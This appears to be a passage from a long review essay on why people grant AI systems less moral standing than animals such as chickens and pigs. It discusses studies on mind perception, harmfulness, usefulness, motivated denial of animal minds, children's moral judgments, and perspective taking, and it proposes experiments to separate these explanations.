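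Beauty is another possible explanation. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine one world full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and another that was a heap of filth, with nobody ever there to see either. He thought it was better for the beautiful world to exist, which suggests that beauty matters even when nobody enjoys it. Beauty may help explain why people value coral reefs and old forests, but it probably explains less about why they value chickens.

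Doran explains Moore's intuition differently, in a way that would make plants fit the mind explanation. He argues that experiencing beauty leads people to represent beautiful things as sentient, and that this false impression is partly why plants seem to have moral standing. He cites a 2011 study by Arico and colleagues in which people took longer to deny that plants feel pain or happiness than their answers for other things would suggest. They showed no such delay for vehicles or nonliving natural things such as clouds. Arico and colleagues concluded that people automatically see plants as sentient and then correct themselves.

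If that's right, a tree may outrank AI partly because it seems to people, at some level, to feel more. But a delay in answering is only indirect evidence of what people intuitively believe, and the results for clouds suggest the argument doesn't extend to rivers. Doran thinks beauty could have the same effect for landscapes, but his two studies tested only plants.

### Harmfulness, human likeness and material

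The capacity to feel doesn't guarantee a high place either. Murderers can suffer as much as anyone else, but the group of villains on the full MES ranked well below trees, evidently because people also consider how harmful a being seems.

In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that people gave harmful animals less moral standing, regardless of how intelligent or able to feel the animals seemed. Their judgments depended mainly on whether an animal had a harmful disposition, rather than on whether it could act on it. The effect came mostly from concern for human welfare.

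Harmfulness may also change how much mind people perceive. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* treats feelings and autonomy as the main influences on perceived mind, but intentions also seem to matter. Swiderska and Kuester, in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, varied whether a robot meant well or ill, and Ladak and colleagues report that people credited well-meaning robots with more capacity to feel. The six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* linked harmful conduct to lower perceived agency, and through it to lower moral standing. Perceived mind may therefore explain some of the effect of harmfulness, even though Piazza and colleagues found an independent effect in animals.

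Many people see AI as dangerous. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 51% of US adults in 2021 thought AI might harm them personally, and 48% in 2023 agreed that it was a likely cause of human extinction. Ladak and colleagues suspect that moral judgment and cooperation had such large effects in the conjoint experiment because people who find AI threatening may reserve the most concern for AIs that show good intentions.

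But fear doesn't explain the ranking of real systems very well. Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero seem harmless, yet both ranked near the bottom for moral patiency. The Tesla, which can kill people, was among the top four. Pauketat and Anthis also found no reliable link between feeling threatened by robots and excluding AI from fairness. Harmfulness may lower the standing of AI in general, or of a frightening future system, but that wouldn't explain why Roomba ranks below an ant.

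A human-like body may raise an AI's rank among AIs, but it can't explain why chickens rank higher. Sophia has a human-like face and can hold a conversation, yet she ranked far below the chicken, which has neither trait. Cooperation and moral judgment can't explain the gap either, since nobody expects a chicken to act on moral principles. If an AI needs such qualities to earn concern, people are holding it to a standard they don't apply to livestock.

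One reason for such a double standard would be substratism, the bias against non-biological material, which could lower AI's place even if people believed it had feelings. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) examined the related boundary between humans and machines. Banks showed 442 US participants a video of a human-like, spider-like or plainly mechanical robot and asked them to describe how people might treat it well or badly. Participants could imagine all three kinds of robot benefiting or suffering from human treatment. Banks concluded that a robot's standing may depend on whether people uphold that boundary or let it blur. Because she asked people to imagine moral treatment of robots, her study doesn't show how often they think about it unprompted, only how they think about it when asked.

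### How much of the gap with a chicken could this explain?

The ratings in the 26-entity survey give a rough estimate. Suppose people rate a typical AI system at 30 for agency and 5 for experience, and a chicken at 40 for agency and 70 for experience. The chicken's agency figure is close to the score of the AI system Cicero, which tied with the chicken, but the chicken's experience figure is a guess. The equations that Ladak and colleagues fitted to the survey then predict moral patiency scores of about 25 for the AI and 68 for the chicken, a gap of 43 points.

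The equation for AI systems predicts that the AI's patiency would rise to about 61 if people gave it the same mind ratings as the chicken. Perceived mind would then account for 36 points of the 43-point gap, or roughly 85%. If the chicken's experience rating were 50 instead of 70, the share would be about 75%.

This estimate is probably too high, because liking an AI in general could have raised both ratings. It also assumes that the pattern holds for an AI that seems to feel as much as a chicken, which is far above the average rating for any system in the survey.

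The Corion experiments suggest a much weaker effect than the survey does. In experiment 2, the sentient description raised perceived sentience by 63 points. In the survey's equation for AI systems alone, a 63-point increase in perceived experience goes with about 27 more points of moral patiency out of 100. In the experiment, moral treatment rose by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, equivalent to 6 points out of 100. But this estimate is probably too low, because the moral questions were about AI in general and not about Corion.

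The comparison between digital humans and chimpanzees falls in between. Ratings of suffering and intelligence explain about half of the gap in how bad people think it would be to harm them. Half is also a reasonable middle estimate for AI and the chicken, though the true share could be much smaller or larger. Part of the rest probably comes from traits a chicken would have even if nobody thought it could feel, such as being alive.

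None of these experiments both varied an AI's feelings and measured concern for the AI and a farm animal. *Sacrificing the One for the Many*, a conference presentation, comes closest in design. The researchers gave participants a neutral or humanising description of a human, a dog or a human-looking robot, then tested their willingness to sacrifice it for humans. But the animal was a dog, which ranks far above a chicken, and humanising a robot may change more than how much it seems to feel.

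In a better experiment, researchers would describe a particular AI and a particular chicken as having various levels of feeling, then ask participants how much each can feel and how wrong it would be to harm it. If participants who thought the two felt equally also thought harming them was equally wrong, doubts about AI's mind would be enough to explain the gap.

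## Does being useful lower the standing of animals and machines?

Doubts about whether AI has a mind don't fully explain the gap in moral standing between AI and chickens. Perhaps people also care less about AI because they see it as something to use. They keep chickens for eggs and meat, and they use chatbots to write emails. If using something makes people care less about it, both should rank low, and both do rank below pets.

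But chickens are useful too, so usefulness can explain why AI ranks below them only if it lowers AI's standing more. This is plausible, since a chatbot exists only because a company built it to do a job, while a hen would look for food and raise chicks whether or not anyone wanted her eggs.

Usefulness could affect a being's standing in three ways:

- Motivated denial: people who want to keep using a being persuade themselves that it can't feel much.
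- Categorisation: people file it as "food" or "a tool" and never ask about its interests. This requires no guilt and no personal stake.
- Property value: damaging a useful thing costs somebody money or help, so damaging it seems more wrong.

Motivated denial and categorisation lower a being's standing, while its value as property gives it more protection. These effects could cancel out, so a study that only compared useful beings with useless ones might find no difference.

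### Do meat-eaters deny that animals have minds?

Most research on motivated denial is about meat. Many people dislike harming animals but enjoy eating them, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find it unpleasant when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs, and they try to reduce the conflict. Some give up meat, while others may decide that cows don't feel much.

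In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected whether they thought the cow had the mental states needed to suffer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that eating beef reduces concern for animals than that it leads people to deny animals have minds.

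*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of whether Australian students deny minds to the animals they eat. In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less edible they found it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought it would be to eat it (0.80). People may avoid eating animals that already seem to have rich minds, so these correlations don't show that eating animals changes how people see them.

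The second study was an experiment with 66 meat-eaters. They saw a cow or a sheep in a field and read that it would move to other paddocks and eat grass. After a five-minute task, they saw the other animal and read that it would be killed, butchered and sent to supermarkets. They rated each animal's mind from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one going to slaughter.

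The third study is the best evidence of a motive. After rating the mind of a cow or a sheep, 120 students wrote an essay about how meat from the other animal gets from the farm to the supermarket. They had a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them, and some expected to taste the meat and others the apples. They then rated the mind of the animal in their essay. The average rating fell from 4.31 for the first animal to 4.03 for the second among students expecting meat, but stayed at about 4.4 among those expecting apples. Both groups had just been thinking about animals as food, so categorisation alone doesn't explain why only one group lowered its ratings.

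### Do the results replicate?

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Tyler Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from repeating the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) describes two looser replications in which Americans chose a meat dish to cook. Some then saw a picture of a cow or pig being slaughtered, while others only read about the slaughter.

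The table compares ratings of grazing animals with ratings of animals going to slaughter. The last column shows each drop divided by the typical spread of the ratings. These values differ from the published effect sizes of 0.40 for Bastian and colleagues and 0.30 for Jacobs and colleagues, which were calculated with a different formula.

| Experiment | Participants | Grazing | Slaughter | Drop in standard deviations |
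|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, with picture | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 (not significant) |

The effect appears to be real but small. In the first two experiments, everybody rated the grazing animal first, so ratings could have fallen for another reason. But Tan and colleagues varied the order in their first study and still found a drop. Bastian and colleagues also gave the same task to 57 vegetarians, whose ratings didn't change.

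The text-only result counts as a failure to replicate because Bastian and colleagues also used text to remind people of slaughter. Tan and colleagues asked about "cows" or "pigs" in general in that study, and people may be slower to change their view of a whole species than of one animal. The drops with and without the picture didn't differ reliably, so a picture may not be essential.

The evidence that people deny animals' minds to protect themselves is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the tasting experiment. *The ‘me’ in meat* tests the motive by "affirming the self", a procedure meant to reduce people's need to defend their self-image. If meat-eaters deny minds to protect that image, affirmation should lead them to see more mind in animals, but there was no evidence that it did. Affirmation made eating animals seem more wrong in two early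 experiments, but a preregistered experiment with 719 people didn't reproduce that effect.

A drop of 0.15 standard deviations may be too small on its own to explain where people rank a chicken, but these experiments measure only the effect of one more reminder on people who have eaten meat for years. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated conflict may gradually change how people see the animals they eat. The vegetarians in their research rated the grazing animals' minds about three quarters of a point higher than the meat-eaters did, although some may have given up meat because they already saw more mind in animals.

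### When an animal's intelligence counts for less

People might also accept that an animal has a mind and still give it less weight. Piazza and Loughnan (2016) tested this with intelligence in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, starting with an invented alien species, the trablans. When 59 Americans imagined being scientists who could hunt trablans for food, 94% voted against hunting them if the trablans were intelligent and 61% if they weren't.

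Next, 143 British pork-eaters read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either more or less intelligent than dogs. They also read that people farm and eat the animal (pigs in the West, tapirs in Asia and South America, or trablans on a distant planet). They answered questions such as how guilty they would feel about eating it and how wrong that would be. In another experiment, 117 people read about pigs and answered either for themselves or for "John", a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon.

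| Animal and point of view | Moral standing if less intelligent (0–100) | If intelligent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig, own view | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapir, own view | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablan, own view | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| Pig, own view (John experiment) | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Pig, John's expected view | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 |

Piazza and Loughnan concluded that intelligence matters except when people eat the animal themselves. Intelligence had a significant effect for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs, yet the three effects did not differ reliably from one another, so the comparison between species is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. The difference between participants' own views and John's was reliable, and the researchers found it again in data from 168 other people.

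But John eats pigs too, so the experiment varied whose judgment participants gave, not who ate the animal. People may also expect facts to persuade others more than themselves. Comparing meat-eaters with vegetarians would test the role of eating meat more directly.

Participants thought the intelligent pigs were as intelligent as the tapirs and trablans but gave them about 25 points less moral standing. This finding is more informative for the comparison with AI, because an AI could similarly match a chicken in perceived intelligence and still rank below it. However, Piazza and Loughnan didn't ask how much each animal could feel, so participants may have thought the pigs felt less.

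### Calling an animal food

People can categorise an animal as food without being served it. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, where none of them had been. One group read only about the animal, and a second also read that it often died when storms knocked it out of trees. A third read that local people hunted and ate it, and a fourth that they ate only animals that storms had killed.

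Participants thought the tree kangaroo would suffer less if harmed when they were told that people ate it. Being told that it died but wasn't eaten had no effect, and it made no difference whether hunters or storms killed it. Participants had no meal of their own to justify, so motivated denial is an unlikely explanation. The measured effect was large, about 0.9 standard deviations, but each group had only about 20 people, so the true effect could be much smaller.

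This may also help explain why the students expecting apples didn't lower their ratings. A tree kangaroo is new to most Americans, so calling it food changes how they categorize it. Australian students already think of cows and sheep as food, so they learn nothing new from an essay about beef.

A similar effect could have widened the gap between AI and the chicken in the 26-entity survey. The survey described the machines as products and the chicken partly as an animal with a life of its own. Describing a broiler chicken only by its growth rate and price might have narrowed the gap.

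### Does a robot's purpose change how people treat it?

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, varied the stated purpose of robots while keeping other information the same. In their first study, 151 people in London read about robots that could work in shops, robots that could keep lonely people company, or the same robots with no stated purpose. On a scale from 0 to 100, the companion robots averaged 25.9 for emotion, the shop robots 13.5 and the robots with no purpose 11.6. All three scored similarly for cognition, between 65 and 69.

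People thought that social robots had more emotion than robots built for profit or robots with no stated purpose. Building a robot for profit did not change how much emotion people thought it had. A second study with 50 people found the same pattern.

Wang and Krumhuber suggest that people assume robots have an economic purpose unless told otherwise. If so, usefulness may already have lowered the ratings of the robots with no stated purpose. Another of their experiments, in which 172 people rated pictures of robots, partly tests this. A robot with low economic value scored 23.0 for emotion, about the same as one with no description (21.9), so low economic value didn't make the robot seem more able to feel. But people may still see a robot that earns little as a tool, just a bad one, so this result doesn't rule out categorisation.

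In the last experiment, 110 people imagined that they could shield three of four robots from an electromagnetic shock. They rated, on scales that ran up to 7, how willing they were to let each robot take the shock and how much pain and sadness it would feel.

| Robot's value | Pain and sadness it would feel | Willingness to let it take the shock |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
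| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |

Participants protected profitable robots far more than unprofitable ones, though they didn't think the profitable robots would feel more. Perceived feeling therefore can't explain the difference, but property value can, since people also rescue a laptop before an old radio. Participants protected social robots only slightly more than profitable ones, even though they thought the social robots would feel much more.

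Wang and Krumhuber interpret the results for social robots as evidence of moral concern. But people may save a companion robot partly because a lonely person needs it, just as they save a profitable robot because a company needs it. The same problem affects studies that ask how wrong it is to "harm" a machine, such as the self-driving car in the 26-entity survey.

How an animal or machine is used therefore seems to matter more than whether it is useful. In the conjoint experiment, people also saw harming an AI as more wrong if it provided companionship. Many dogs are useful as company too, and dogs rank at the top of the animal lists.

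### Should robots be tools or more like working animals?

In the 2021 AIMS survey, 80% of people with an opinion agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. Pauketat and colleagues based this item on "Robots Should Be Slaves", a 2010 essay by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own. She argues that robots should be tools because people design them and choose their goals. She also argues that treating robots as persons would divert care and resources from humans and let owners and manufacturers shift blame onto machines. She thinks people should avoid building robots that they would have moral obligations to.

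One reply is that ownership and design don't remove a being's interests. Farmers own hens and breeders shape them, but a hen can still suffer. Bryson could answer that engineers, unlike farmers, can choose to build something that doesn't suffer. This answer works only if engineers can tell whether what they build suffers, and neither the public nor the AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* were confident that people would be able to.

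In her 2021 book *The New Breed*, the robot ethicist Kate Darling compares robots with working animals. She points out that people have long used animals to plough, carry loads, fight and keep them company. Animals did these jobs with abilities different from ours, and societies found ways to hold owners responsible for harm their animals caused. Darling also expects people to become attached to some robots and want to protect them, as they do with some animals.

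An ox has needs of its own and can suffer, while a robot may have neither needs nor feelings. Comparing robots to working animals can help us predict how people will treat robots and decide who should pay when one causes damage, but it can't settle whether robots can be wronged. How people have treated animals is also a poor moral guide, because affection has protected dogs much better than pigs.

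The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2011 that people's relations with robots, like their relations with animals, depend on how the other being appears to them in a particular setting. The same rabbit can be kept as a pet in one home and eaten in another. This fits Wang and Krumhuber's results well, since changing a robot's purpose changed how much people thought it could feel. But appearances explain how people treat a being without justifying that treatment, since the rabbit's capacity to suffer is the same in both homes.

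The 80% figure doesn't show that most Americans see AI as a mere tool. People who felt more threatened by AI were more likely to want it to be subservient, so some may have been thinking about safety. People can also want AI to obey and still care about it, as they do with dogs. In the same survey, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. If the same people gave an opinion on both statements, at least 55% agreed with both.

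### Who gains from denying that AI can feel?

People engage in motivated denial to resolve a conflict. Someone who eats pork may suspect that pigs suffer and want to avoid the thought, but someone who thinks ChatGPT feels about as much as a rock has no such discomfort when asking it for a recipe. Motivated denial is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people currently rank AI low, though it could matter more if they came to believe that AI might suffer.

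The limited evidence on users fits this. In the 2021 AIMS survey, owning a robot or AI device did not reliably predict how much moral consideration people gave AI. In the 26-entity survey, people who were more familiar with AI rated its moral patiency slightly higher. If users were denying AI's mind to protect their habits, we would expect them to rate it lower. But most devices people owned in 2021 were things like robot vacuum cleaners, which give their owners little reason to feel guilty.

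*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people will dismiss AI sentience because accepting it could mean costly rights and protections, and that groups with a financial interest will campaign against recognising it. It draws a parallel with people who deny that the animals they eat have minds, but presents the role of such motives as a question for research.

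Companies can also influence what their chatbots say about themselves. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 AI models, AI labs have strong incentives to train their models to deny being conscious whether or not the denial is true. Those incentives may not be why a lab trains its models this way, since it might also want to avoid misleading its users. Either way, if many chatbots deny having feelings, the public may see less mind in them even without a motive to do so.

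Other interests may encourage people to believe that a machine is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) suggests that users who want companionship, or developers who want to promote a product or attract investment, may keep believing that a chatbot is conscious despite evidence against it. People who eat pork, by contrast, gain nothing from believing that pigs feel.

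### Usefulness can work by lowering perceived mind

AI's usefulness and doubts about whether it has a mind could both help explain its low moral standing. A person may see a chatbot as a tool, therefore think it feels nothing, and so care little about it.

The tree kangaroo experiment shows how this could work. Calling the animal food lowered its perceived capacity to suffer (a standardised coefficient of −0.403), and a lower perceived capacity to suffer went with less moral concern (0.511). Multiplying the two gives the effect on concern that passes through perceived suffering:

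−0.403 × 0.511 = −0.206

The total effect on concern was −0.187, which leaves only 0.019 for all other paths combined. A researcher who looked only at perceived suffering would conclude that it explained everything and miss that calling the animal food had lowered it. However, the total effect was not quite significant, and participants answered the questions about suffering and concern together, so they might have lost concern for the animal first and then rated its suffering lower to match.

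By a rough estimate, doubts about mind explain half of the gap between AI and a chicken. Usefulness could still explain more than the other half, because it could cause some of those doubts. It could also lower concern without changing perceived mind, as may have happened with the intelligent pigs, or increase protection by making an animal or machine valuable as property.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

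A good test would vary sentience and usefulness independently for an animal and an AI. People would probably not believe that a chicken feels nothing, so the animal could be a newly discovered ground bird. Participants would read about either the bird or a new AI system. They would read that scientists have established either that it feels pain and pleasure as strongly as a chicken does or that it feels nothing.

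In the useful version, a company farms the bird for meat or sells the AI as a bookkeeping assistant. In the other version, the bird lives wild and the AI keeps running on an old server that nobody uses. Participants who read a useful version would imagine that either they or people in another country eat the bird or use the AI every week.

They would then rate how much the being can feel and how wrong it would be to harm it. They would also rate how wrong the harm would be if the owner had agreed to it, to separate concern for the being from concern for its owner. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in these ratings.

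| Explanation | Effect of usefulness on perceived feeling | Effect of usefulness on how wrong harm seems | Distinctive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about mind alone | None | None | The AI and the bird get equal concern when people think they feel equally |
| Motivated denial | Lowers it | Lowers it | The effect is stronger when participants imagine using the being themselves |
| Categorisation | Lowers it, or makes people give it less weight | Lowers it | The effect is just as strong when only strangers use the being |
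| Property value | None | Raises it | The effect disappears when the owner agrees to the harm |

More than one pattern could appear at once. For instance, usefulness might make people think a being feels less and also give less weight to the feeling they still see in it. Reading that a being is sentient would then raise concern less for a useful being than for a useless one, even if both seemed equally able to feel.

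To explain why AI ranks below a chicken, usefulness would also have to lower concern for the AI more than for the bird. If people thought the unused, sentient AI and the wild, sentient bird had equal capacity to feel, but still ranked the AI well below the bird, usefulness would not be the reason. Substratism or the value people place on living things would be more likely explanations. People may see even an unused AI as a tool, though, so researchers would need to ask participants what they thought it was for.

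The experiment would need about 1,400 participants, half reading about useful beings and half about useless ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in ratings of 0.15 standard deviations, the size found in most of the meat experiments. Testing whether the effect is larger for AI than for the bird would take several times as many.

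## Who places AI closer to animals?

The rankings so far are averages, and some groups differ from them. Science-fiction fans and younger adults, for example, give AI more consideration than most people do. But they may care more about animals too, and they place AI closer to a chicken only if their extra concern for AI is greater than their extra concern for the chicken.

Children are a natural group to start with, because they have had less time to pick up adult views of either animals or machines.

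### Children put animals closer to people

In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) told participants that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, with one to 100 on board. Participants could also say they couldn't decide. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the 207 children (aged 5 to 9) saved the dogs, while 61% of the 222 adults saved the person. Most children also saved ten pigs over one person, though they valued pigs less than dogs.

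To rule out children who were simply choosing the fuller boat, the researchers also asked about one person against ten worms and one person against ten plates, and excluded children who failed both. In a second study, 61 children aged 7 to 9 and 64 adults said which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. Children again favoured humans less than adults did, so children's greater fondness for animals doesn't fully explain the difference. *Becoming speciesist* (2025) found the same difference between children and adults in the US and Spain when the choice was between humans and monkeys.

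Children rank pets above livestock. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, 151 children aged 4 to 10 placed 24 pictures of people, animals, plants and objects on a mat with three rings, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. The researchers' model implies that the odds of a pet being placed in a ring for greater concern were about 5.8 times the odds for a food animal among younger children, and 2.7 times among older ones. The gap narrowed at least partly because older children cared less about cats.

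None of the 24 pictures showed a robot. The closest category was objects, which included a plate. Children of all ages placed objects above villains, whereas the American adults in Pauketat and Anthis's survey placed robots and AI below murderers. But a plate is a poor substitute for a robot, so researchers have to ask children about robots directly.

### Younger children think a robot can be hurt

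In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushed a character named Drew to the ground or called Drew a mean name. Some children heard that Drew was a boy, others that Drew was a robot, and others a toy bear. The researchers then gave the same task to 156 US adults. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

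| Rating of Drew | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: toy bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (such as memory and planning) | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience (such as fear and hunger) | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much the incident hurt him | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the incident hurt the robot no more than it hurt the toy bear, while children thought it hurt the robot nearly as much as it hurt the boy. But children gave the toy bear a high score too, so much of the robot's score may reflect a general readiness to say that a character in a story can be hurt. When the researchers counted only whether children said yes or no, the answers for the boy, the robot and the bear didn't differ reliably.

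The clearest evidence that views change with age comes from two further experiments, in which children aged 5 to 10 each judged all the characters. In the first, 148 children said whether it was okay to mistreat each character. Older children were more accepting of mistreating the robot, relative to the boy, and thought the robot felt less. Across the characters, children's views of how much a character could feel predicted their moral judgments better than their views of how well it could think. This fits the idea that doubts about a machine's mind lower its standing.

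In the second, 151 children received four tokens that they could keep and exchange for a prize or give to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. They made a separate decision for each recipient. On average, children didn't give the robot reliably less than the boy, and they gave the rock less than either. Older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock, relative to the boy.

Some children gave tokens even to the rock. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that they may have been playing along or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter. But if older children had only stopped pretending, we might expect their ratings of the robot's and the bear's feelings to fall by similar amounts. In the token experiment, the robot's rating fell more steeply with age (a standardised coefficient of −0.32, compared with −0.21 for the bear). This suggests that children learn something about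 robots in particular, though the bear's rating may have had less room to fall.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, studied even younger children, preschoolers in China. They showed the children a vehicle heading towards one or more characters and asked whether to press a switch that would send it towards others instead. The children then rated how appropriate their choice was. The characters in each dilemma were either all humans or all robots, so no child had to choose between a human and a robot.

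In the first study, 36 children with an average age of 5.7 rated characters who followed or broke social rules such as queuing. Their ratings were similar for humans and robots. In the second study, the characters had behaved morally or immorally. Children thought it was more appropriate to save an immoral human than an immoral robot, but they made no such distinction between a moral human and a moral robot. Children may therefore think that bad behaviour makes a robot less worthy of protection than a human. The difference between the two studies was not statistically significant, so Zeng and colleagues call it suggestive.

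### Would a child put a robot beside a pig?

These experiments don't show whether children or adults place robots closer to farm animals. The boat and ring studies include farm animals but no robots, while the studies of Drew, the tokens and the runaway vehicle include robots but no animals. Children seem to place both pigs and robots closer to humans than adults do, so the distance between pigs and robots could be smaller, larger or about the same in childhood.

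Sommer and colleagues (2019), in *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents*, came closer to the right design by asking children aged 4 to 10 about living, non-living and artificial things. Wilks and colleagues report that the children thought it equally wrong to physically harm a dog and a child, but more wrong to give away a child than a dog. The only animal they mention is a dog. Children rank pets well above food animals, so a robot that ranked below a dog could still rank above a pig.

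The question also matters for explaining adult rankings. In the Sentience Institute podcast interview *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion*, Wilks says the leading explanation for the animal results is that children learn from others to put humans first. Children tend to favour their own group strongly by about age four, but their preference for humans over animals is still weak at ten. Wilks suggests that young children may start with a broad rule to help others. She stresses that the research is at an early stage and that social learning is probably only part of the explanation.

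Social learning may lead children to place humans further ahead of both pigs and robots as they grow older, but for different reasons. A child who learns how a robot works may have good reason to stop thinking that it feels hungry, whereas a child who learns that pigs are food hasn't learned that pigs feel less.

### Do people who care about animals put AI closer to them?

In the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that being vegan predicted more moral consideration of AI. One might expect this, since many vegans already reject the idea that only humans matter. People who showed more concern for animals and the environment also tended to show more for AI.

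Diet made no reliable difference in the smaller survey by Pauketat and Anthis, but that comparison grouped together everyone who restricted animal products. The two results can both be right, because some of these people restrict their diet for health reasons, and combining them with ethical vegans could hide a difference. But vegans are rare, so the AIMS survey of 1,232 people probably included few of them, and its result needs repeating.

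The survey method may also partly explain the links between concern for animals, the environment and AI. Participants answered the questions about AI before those about animals and the environment, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent. Others may tend to agree with statements, whatever they are about.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't mean that people rank AI and animals close together. In the table, four invented people rate their concern for each from 1 to 7.

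| Person | Animals | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation here is 1 because the people who care more about animals also care more about AI, even though all four place AI three points lower. A correlation compares each rating with the average for that kind of being, so it stays the same if everyone's AI rating drops by a point. Concern for AI and animals can therefore rise together in AIMS even though sentient AIs scored about 1.2 standard deviations below animals and the environment on deserving a place in the moral circle.

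A group that cares more about AI does not necessarily place it closer to animals. For example, if meat-eaters rated animals at 5 and AI at 3, while vegans rated animals at 7 and AI at 4, vegans would care more about AI but have a gap of three points instead of two.

This may well be what happens with farm animals, because vegans have an obvious reason to rate them higher than meat-eaters do. Bastian and colleagues found that vegetarians saw more mind in cows and sheep than meat-eaters did. But people who put animals at the top of a scale can't move them any higher, which would make the gap between their animal and AI ratings look smaller than it is. Someone could use the public AIMS data to calculate this gap for each person and see whether it differs by diet, though only for "animals" in general.

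### Imagining the life of a pig or a digital worker

In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis tested whether imagining another being's feelings increases concern for it. In one experiment, 271 Americans read about a pig that lived in a crowded indoor space before being slaughtered. In the other, 273 read about an "emulation", a human-level AI made by scanning a human brain in detail and building a software model of it. The emulation worked in unpleasant conditions in a factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete.

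The researchers asked some participants to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, asked others to stay objective, and gave a third group neither instruction. Participants then rated their moral concern from 1 to 7. The instructions did not reliably change overall concern for pigs or emulations.

Participants who imagined the being's feelings did report more empathy, such as compassion and tenderness, than those who tried to stay objective. They also chose circles that overlapped more to show how connected they felt to the being, a measure known as self-other overlap. People who felt more empathy and overlap tended to express more moral concern.

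The researchers estimated each indirect effect by multiplying two links. For the pig, the instruction to stay objective lowered empathy by 0.24 in standardised terms, and each unit of empathy went with 0.39 more moral concern, so the effect through empathy was:

−0.24 × 0.39 = −0.09

The table shows how staying objective, rather than imagining the being's feelings, changed moral concern through each route. The effects don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

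| Route | Farmed pig | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Through empathy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Through self-other overlap | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Any other route | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Total | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

Staying objective seems to have reduced concern by weakening empathy and self-other overlap, but increased it in some other way. Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants who stayed objective may have reasoned that a being's species or material is irrelevant to its moral worth.

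Another possible explanation is that kind people report both more empathy and more moral concern, even if empathy doesn't cause the concern. The model would then overestimate the negative routes, and because the total effect is close to zero, it would have to show a positive route to balance them. The researchers caution that the link between these feelings and moral concern is only a correlation.

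People who tried to imagine the emulation's feelings felt no more empathy or overlap than people who read the story without instructions. For the pig, imagining its feelings reliably increased overlap but not empathy. Ladak and colleagues speculate that asking people to take an emulation's perspective has little effect because emulations are so remote from everyday life.

The two experiments also offer a rare comparison between an AI and a farm animal other than the chicken. Averaged across the three groups, moral concern was about 4.9 for farmed pigs and 4.0 for emulations, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, compared with 1.2 in AIMS. Emulations ranked below pigs even though they are copies of human minds and their story described their distress in detail, advantages that "sentient robots/AIs" lacked. However, participants found the emulation story much less believable than the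 pig story (2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3).

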